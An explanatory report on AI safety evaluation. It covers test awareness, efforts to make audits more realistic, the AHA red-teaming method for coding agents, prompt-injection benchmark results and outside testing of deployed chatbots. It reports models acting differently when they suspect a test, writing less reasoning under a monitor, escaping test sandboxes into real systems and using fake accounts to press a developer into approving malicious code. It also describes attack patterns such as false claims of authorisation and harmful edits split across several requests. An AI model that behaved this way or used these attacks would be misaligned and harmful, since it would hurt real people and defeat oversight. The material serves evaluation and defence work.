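In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 seems to suggest a larger effect, but cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report the effect's size or direction. Awareness could have made the model's choices better or worse, or changed something trivial.

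To measure the effect of test awareness, researchers have to compare the target's behaviour with and without it. One way is to find the pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising a test, suppress it, and run the same scene again. Anthropic tried this on Mythos Preview. In later Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, misaligned behaviour increased when researchers reduced the models' awareness of being tested. The ordinary audit may therefore have made those models look better than they were, but the same internal pattern may also contribute to caution in general, in which case suppressing it would make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising the test.

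In some other models, lower test awareness has coincided with *less* concerning behaviour. A model that recognises a test may treat the scene as unreal and its actions as harmless, rather than try to pass.

An accident at UK AISI in the summer of 2026 showed how serious the consequences of that can be. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

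UK AISI then recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So its belief that everything was simulated may have been more an excuse than a mistake. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less strikingly.

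Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the target reasons that the scene is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a target that behaves well only when it recognises a test also produces a clean result. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Either could improve the scores in the same way, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

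Awareness can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. According to UK AISI, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at keeping their reasoning free of whatever a tester tells them to omit, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. If a future model voices less suspicion, testers won't know from that alone whether it suspects less or leaves more of its suspicion unwritten.

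### Filters for unrealistic scenes

Anthropic designed the second version of Petri to remove clues that reveal a test. Following Souly and colleagues, it separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. Task clues can be hard to avoid. For example, a test of whether a model abuses power has to give the model power, which may look suspicious however well the auditor writes the scene. Environment clues, such as an implausible user, contradictory tool results or an obviously planted temptation, come from poor work by the auditor and can be avoided.

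Anthropic added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends back any that are too implausible for the auditor to rewrite. The researchers also revised the seeds by hand. Vague seeds had left the auditor to invent details, often badly, so they added more background, used more varied names and places, and removed statements that nobody was supervising the target.

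They tested both changes on ten models. For the Claude models, the median reduction in voiced suspicion was:

- 21.7% with the revised seeds alone
- 37.2% with the classifier alone
- 47.3% with both

If the two changes worked independently, their combined reduction would be 1 − (0.783 × 0.628), or about 51%. The measured reduction is close to that, so the classifier and the new seeds probably dealt with mostly different clues. These are relative reductions, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 60% of transcripts would still do so in about 32%.

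The researchers had also revised the scenes based on which ones made models say they suspected a test. They expected unspoken awareness to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much. A target can stop remarking that a scene looks like a test and still recognise it as one, just as a trained attacker can score well on a measure of variety without finding a new technique.

For most models, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same when the scenes were made more realistic. This is mildly reassuring, since a large rise would have suggested that the models had been behaving well because they suspected a test. A smaller effect is still possible, because the more realistic scenes also made the temptations harder to notice. The targets may have been less suspicious, which would raise the rate, but they may also have had fewer chances to misbehave, which would lower it.

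### Scenes built from real use

Researchers can also build scenes from real material. Some take recorded conversations with users and let the target continue from a point partway through. Others give the auditor real files and data, or let the target use tools on a working computer system instead of giving it invented results. These methods make scenes more realistic, but somebody has to collect suitable material for each kind of task.

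Meridian Labs and UK AISI developed Dish, an add-on for the third version of Petri. According to Meridian Labs, Dish runs the target inside the harness that the target's developer has released, such as a command-line coding agent, with that harness's own system prompt and tools. The auditor no longer has to invent the system prompt and tools, so it has fewer opportunities to make mistakes, but it still plays the user and writes the tool results.

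In tests on 24 coding scenes, Dish raised the realism win rate for all five targets but barely changed how often they voiced suspicion or how badly they behaved. Evidently, a scene can become harder for a target to distinguish from real use without making the target less likely to voice suspicion, so reporting only the win rate or only the rate of voiced suspicion may give the wrong impression of how realistic an audit is.

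Researchers working with UK AISI and Anthropic also used the target as an editor. The auditor drafts its next move, the target criticises the draft for realism, and the auditor revises it. The target then chooses between the new draft and the best earlier one. Several of these contests can run in parallel before a final round. The method roughly tripled the win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and cut voiced suspicion by about half. The win rate still stayed below 50%, so fewer than about one in six audits of these models must have passed for real use before the editing.

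Concerning behaviour rose slightly in the two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the revised scenes were more gradual and detailed, and the simulated users less blunt, which may be why the scores alone can't explain these changes. The Claude models may have behaved worse because they were less likely to suspect a test, or because a believable user wears down a model's resistance more effectively. GPT-5.5 may have behaved better because its scenes were less harmful.

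### Do auditing agents make the problem worse?

One language model, the auditor, may write everything a target sees in an audit, from the user's messages to the company's emails and databases. Real material comes from many people and programs, and it varies in style and contains irrelevant details and errors. Any habits the auditor has appear in thousands of scenes, so a target that learns to recognise them in one can recognise them in the rest. Anthropic found such habits when it reviewed Petri's transcripts, including recurring behaviour that no real user would show. Petri and its seeds are also public, so future models may learn about them in training.

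Targets may recognize a test less from the wording of the user's messages than from other parts of the scenario. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write prompts that were hard to distinguish from those of real users, then gave one of these models to Petri's auditor as a tool, but the audits did not become more realistic. Perhaps the auditor used the tool badly, but it is also likely that the plot or the tool results revealed the test.

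A person writing scenes by hand would have more varied ideas, but couldn't check every message in thousands of conversations or rewrite each one several times. An auditing agent can, and an improvement such as the realism classifier immediately applies to every seed, so in this respect realism takes much less work with agents.

With the target as editor, computing power still had to double for each roughly equal gain in the win rate. The researchers also tried using a similar amount of computing power on longer audits, with up to 235 turns instead of 30 and permission to go back and try again. These audits were less realistic but turned up more concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Longer audits may therefore find more faults than more realistic ones in models that rarely adjust their behaviour to a test. Testers who suspect that a model does adjust have more reason to use the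 computing power to make the audit realistic.

The editing method also relies on the target to report honestly what looks fake. A target could approve a scene with an obvious flaw to help it recognise future audits, and the win rate would rise because the same model decides which transcript looks real. Using a different model as the editor would remove that conflict of interest, but that model might miss clues that the target detects.

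## Agentic attacks on products in use

A product built on a language model can change from week to week. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex combines a model with instructions, tools, permission checks and filters, and its maker can change any of them in an update. If a saved attack then stops working, the maker may have fixed the fault it exploited, or the update may only have changed a detail the attack relied on, such as the name of a tool, and left the fault in place.

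An attacker that saves only its successful prompts can't tell these cases apart. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker, AHA, that also saves the reason each attack worked. An earlier paper, *RedCodeAgent* (2025), describes an agent with a memory and a toolbox of attack methods, whose targets included the commercial coding products Cursor and Codeium. AHA adds a record that a tester can check against the next version of the product.

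### Recording why an attack works

Mao and colleagues call each record a vulnerability concept. It describes how the attack works, the condition it needs, the harm it causes and the evidence that would refute the explanation, along with an example. In one concept, a coding agent treats a user's claim to own a credential as proof of ownership. The attack works only if the agent can take a privileged action without separate authorisation. Evidence that the agent verified ownership would refute the explanation. AHA confirmed this concept eight times and never refuted it.

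AHA finds concepts by running a loop of experiments, modelled on software that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 for agents that do research. One round goes like this:

1. A lead agent picks a test case and a purpose for the round. It can look for a new kind of weakness, pursue one that has already led to a success, try a known one in a different category, or retest a doubtful one.
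2. Another agent writes down a hypothesis about why the target will fail, including what would refute it.
3. An attack designer writes an attack based on that hypothesis.
4. The software runs the attack in a fresh, isolated container, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether the target caused the harm.
5. A reviewing agent compares the record of the run with the hypothesis and labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

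AHA states its hypothesis before it attacks, so it can't make up an explanation to fit a success it has already seen. Every ten rounds, a critic with no memory of the earlier work looks for gaps in coverage, poor hypotheses and signs that AHA is gaming the judge. Because these agents work with files, the software also hides the final test cases from them and won't start if the judge's instructions have changed.

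A concept joins the permanent collection after at least three confirmations, one of which must come from a successful attack, and only if

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive runs + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations and one refutation give a score of 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. With a second refutation, the score falls to 4/7, or 0.57, and the concept needs another confirmation. The rule requires three confirmations because a single lucky success would also score 0.67.

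The reviewing agent is a language model, so "confirmed" means only that a model found the explanation consistent with the run's record. It could accept a plausible but wrong explanation, much as a judge can accept a false success.

### How well the concepts worked on new cases

Mao and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with three models from Chinese companies (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on three benchmarks. In AgentHazard, the attacker is the user and spreads a harmful request over several messages. In AgentDyn, the attacker plants text in tool results. DTap, a platform with simulated customer records, medical systems, office workflows and file systems, includes both kinds of attack.

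After the search, the researchers froze the collection of concepts. For each new test case, a model chose one concept and used it to write a single attack. Five rival methods also had one attempt per case, using what they had saved from their own searches. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the two products and three models.

| Benchmark | AHA's concepts | Best rival | Attacks published with the benchmark |
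|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| AgentDyn | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| DTap | 42% | 38% | 43% |
| Average | 47% | 33% | 37% |

AHA beat the best rival method by 14 percentage points on average. But replaying the benchmarks' own attacks, with no search, also beat every rival on average, so the rivals were easy to beat. Several of them are designed to keep searching against each target, but this test allowed them only one attack. The test therefore compares how useful the results saved from a search are, and doesn't show which method attacks best.

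AHA also ran on stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while its rivals wrote their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues ran AHA on Qwen too, against DeepSeek in Claude Code, much of its lead disappeared. It tied with the best of four rivals on AgentHazard and led by one case out of 98 on DTap. It was clearly ahead only on AgentDyn, with 19 of 56 cases against 13.

Tests that removed parts of AHA give better evidence that the recorded explanations help. Removing the statement of what would refute a hypothesis lowered success on new cases by an average of 13 percentage points. In one of the 18 combinations of benchmark, product and model, removing the critic barely changed success during the search (74% to 72%) but cut success on new cases by 18 points.

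AHA attacked its targets 1,228 times in all during the searches, fewer than any rival. That count leaves out the work of the agents that plan and review each attack, so it doesn't show that AHA is cheaper to run.

The search produced 117 concepts, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. The largest, false claims of authorisation, appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations. Attacks in another family split the harm across several steps. In one example, an attacker asks a coding agent for six routine edits to a configuration file. Each is harmless by itself, but together they remove a security scan from the process that checks new code. Fictional framing, which dominated the attacks of some of Tava's trained jailbreakers, appeared in only two combinations.

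### A repaired fault or an attack that no longer fits

Suppose the maker of a coding agent releases an update, and the attack with the false claim of ownership now fails. A tester who has the concept can look for its condition in the record of the run:

- **The agent checked who owned the credential and refused.** The condition is gone, at least in this case, which points to a repair.
- **The agent never reached the credential**, because the update had moved a file that the attack mentioned. This failure is no evidence of a repair, and the tester should write a new attack from the same concept.
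- **The agent reached the credential, checked nothing and still didn't use it.** The recorded explanation was wrong or incomplete.

One failed attack is rarely enough to show that a product has changed, because results vary between runs. If attacks based on a concept used to succeed 47% of the time, AHA's average, five independent failures in a row would happen about 4% of the time even if nothing had changed. At AgentDyn's rate of 23%, 12 failures in a row would be about as unlikely.

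Mao and colleagues haven't yet run the loop on successive versions of a product, which they leave to future work. The closest they came was changing the model or harness. When concepts that AHA had found on one model were used on another, their success rate was on average 88% as high as that of concepts found on the second model. But concepts found on MiniMax succeeded 76% of the time there and only 43% on Kimi, where a new search found concepts that succeeded 71% of the time.

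If a company replaced MiniMax with Kimi and its testers reran only their saved concepts, the product would appear much safer than before, even though it would be nearly as easy to attack. Moving concepts between Claude Code and Codex mattered less, with the moved concepts scoring 6 to 9 points lower than concepts found on the new harness. After an update, testers therefore need to rerun the old concepts to check whether known faults remain, and run a new search to find faults that the update introduced or that the old concepts no longer expose.

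The conditions also suggest where to repair the product. Mao and colleagues wrote one patch for each family, such as a check for authorisation before any privileged action. Together, the patches cut the attack success rate on AgentHazard from 76% to 35%. The best of three general defences, the filter Llama Guard, left it 14 points higher than the patches did. These results are the strongest evidence that AHA's explanations are at least partly right, because a patch aimed at the wrong condition would probably have blocked few attacks.

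However, a third of the attacks still worked. Unlike the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, AHA had no chance to revise its attacks after seeing the patches.

The products in this study also differed from the ones most customers use. Claude Code normally runs Claude and Codex normally runs OpenAI's models, but the researchers ran both with other companies' models. They also turned off the prompts that ask the user to approve an action, so nobody could stop a suspicious command. The success rates therefore aren't estimates of how often an attack on an ordinary user would succeed.

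### A developer's tests before release

A developer can test its own model before anyone relies on it, read the full record of every run, and switch safeguards on and off to see how much each contributes. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

Opus 5 had set a high standard. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections:

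| Model | Attacker succeeds in 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not quoted | 20.0% |

Sol's result usefully adds to OpenAI's own tests because the attacks didn't come from GPT-Red, the attacker that helped train Sol. Sol's 20% was only slightly better than GPT-5.5's 20.8%. It can't be compared with GPT-Red's 3.77% for indirect attacks, which is a rate per attempt. Still, the result suggests that Sol's resistance to GPT-Red carried over only partly to other attackers. Anthropic published these figures and its own models ranked first, but an outside company, Gray Swan, ran the benchmark.

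The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Results for an older model show why both the number of attempts and the safeguards matter. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some cases must have been much harder than others, or 200 attempts would have succeeded in nearly all of them. The two 200-attempt percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, attackers succeeded in three fewer with the safeguards.

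These figures are for a model from February 2026 and don't apply to Opus 5.5. Results without safeguards measure how well the model itself resists attacks, while results with safeguards are closer to what an attacker would face in the product. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on malicious requests in Claude Code and computer use without the safeguards it adds in production. The model refused these requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so the product has to rely more on those safeguards.

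### A repair that opened another way in

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. According to the system card, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a message. *AutoPI* traces this problem in early versions of Opus 5.5 to training against injections in tool results, and the system card shows that some of it remained in the released model.

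Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains why pasted text is harder to handle than tool results. When a tool fetches a web page, the software labels the page as a tool result, which indicates that the text didn't come from the user. If an employee pastes in an email and asks for a summary, the request and the email arrive together in the user's message, and the model has to tell from the wording alone which instructions are the employee's. A model that has learned to distrust tool results may have learned to rely on the label, which pasted text lacks.

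Digital Matters found no figure for the size of the regression, so a company can't tell from the warning how much its risk has grown. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* refers developers who see the problem to guidance on marking pasted text in user messages. The marks give the model some of the missing information, but developers can add them only if they know which words the user pasted.

Anthropic could report the regression because it had tested pasted text as well as tool results. Retesting only the channel being fixed would have shown only improvement. An attacker such as AHA therefore has to repeat its search on parts of the product that nobody meant to change.

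### Tests from outside the company

Outside testers examine the product that customers use, including a business's own instructions, database and plugins. A model developer can't test every combination of these. In *Wild Chatbots*, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues studied 20 plugins that let businesses add a chatbot to their websites, and identified thousands of sites with serious vulnerabilities. Eight of the plugins, in use on more than 1,500 websites, shared one kind of failure.

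A headline could present that last finding as 1,500 vulnerable websites or eight vulnerable plugins. The number of websites better indicates how many businesses are exposed, and the number of plugins better indicates how many repairs are needed. Reports of outside tests also have to include how the testers chose their targets. If they picked bots that looked weak, or bots that all used the same plugin, the share they broke is not an estimate for customer-service bots in general.

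"Compromise" needs a definition too, since it can mean anything from an off-topic joke to the theft of customer data. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports a serious case in which security researchers extracted full customer records through an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft then patched the problem. A test that counted this and a leaked system prompt as one success each would give them the same weight.

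Some of the worst faults are in the ordinary software around the model. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent broke into the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey in February 2026. The attack took less than two hours and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. The agent used SQL injection, a decades-old method that inserts database commands into an input. An attacker that only tried to manipulate the chatbot with prompts could have missed this fault.

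Outside testers usually can't see what happens inside the product. If a support bot replies that a refund is on its way, the tester doesn't know whether the payment system issued one or the bot made it up. Humanbound could check its refund bot's log because it ran the bot, but an outsider's judge has only the reply. Judging attacks by replies alone can therefore count failed attacks as successes and miss actions the bot took without mentioning them.

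The same limit makes AHA's method hard to use from outside. AHA's reviewing agent needs the record of the target's actions to tell whether the condition for an attack was present. In a chat window, a refusal may look the same whether the model recognised the attack, a filter blocked it or the operator had restricted the tester's account. An outsider can still show that a fault survived an update by making an attack work again, but will usually need the maker's logs to show that the maker repaired it.

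### Permission, damage and copies of the product

Customer records on a live product belong to real people, unlike the invented records in a simulation, so leaking one to prove that an attack works can itself be a breach of privacy. Testers can reduce this risk by creating two accounts of their own and trying to reach one account's data from the other.

Before testing begins, ZwillGen, a law firm that tests AI systems, settles which test accounts to use, which environments and data it may touch, which actions it must not take, when to stop, and whom to tell about an urgent finding. It then maps the tools and permissions of the agent under test, and often finds that the agent can do more than the product team intended. Agreeing on limits in advance matters more when the tester is also an agent, because it may try hundreds of actions before a person reads the first one.

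Getting permission to attack a product in use can be complicated. A shop's chatbot, for example, may use one company's plugin, another's model and a third's database. The shop can consent to tests of its own settings, but its consent may not cover an attack that reaches the plugin company's servers, which also hold other shops' data.

The risk of damage also limits what a live test can measure. Estimating a success rate takes many attempts, but each successful attack might issue another refund or delete another file, so responsible testers often have to stop after the first success.

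An agent can do damage even when nobody meant to involve a live system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

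Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but they show that telling an agent to stay within the test is not enough, and that the software has to stop it from leaving. Attacking agents also need containment because text from a target can hijack them, just as their injections hijack other agents.

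A copy of the product with invented data avoids most of these problems and allows as many attempts as the tester's budget permits, but it is hard to make the copy accurate. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine worked in a close simulation and then on the real machine, but attacks don't always carry over. AHA's concepts from DTap succeeded only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn, compared with about 23% for concepts found on AgentDyn itself. Mao and colleagues suggest that many of the DTap concepts transferred poorly to AgentDyn's tools because they depended on systems that keep a lasting record of changes.

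If a copy of the product leaves out a filter or the step where the user approves an action, attacks succeed more often than they would on the live product. If it leaves out a plugin or an old database, the tester misses faults like the one at McKinsey. The operator is best placed to make an accurate copy, with the same version, settings and filters as the live product. A tester can search that copy freely for attacks and then, with permission, try a few of the strongest on the live product using test accounts. The operator also has to update the copy whenever the product changes, or the next round of tests will cover a version that customers no longer use.
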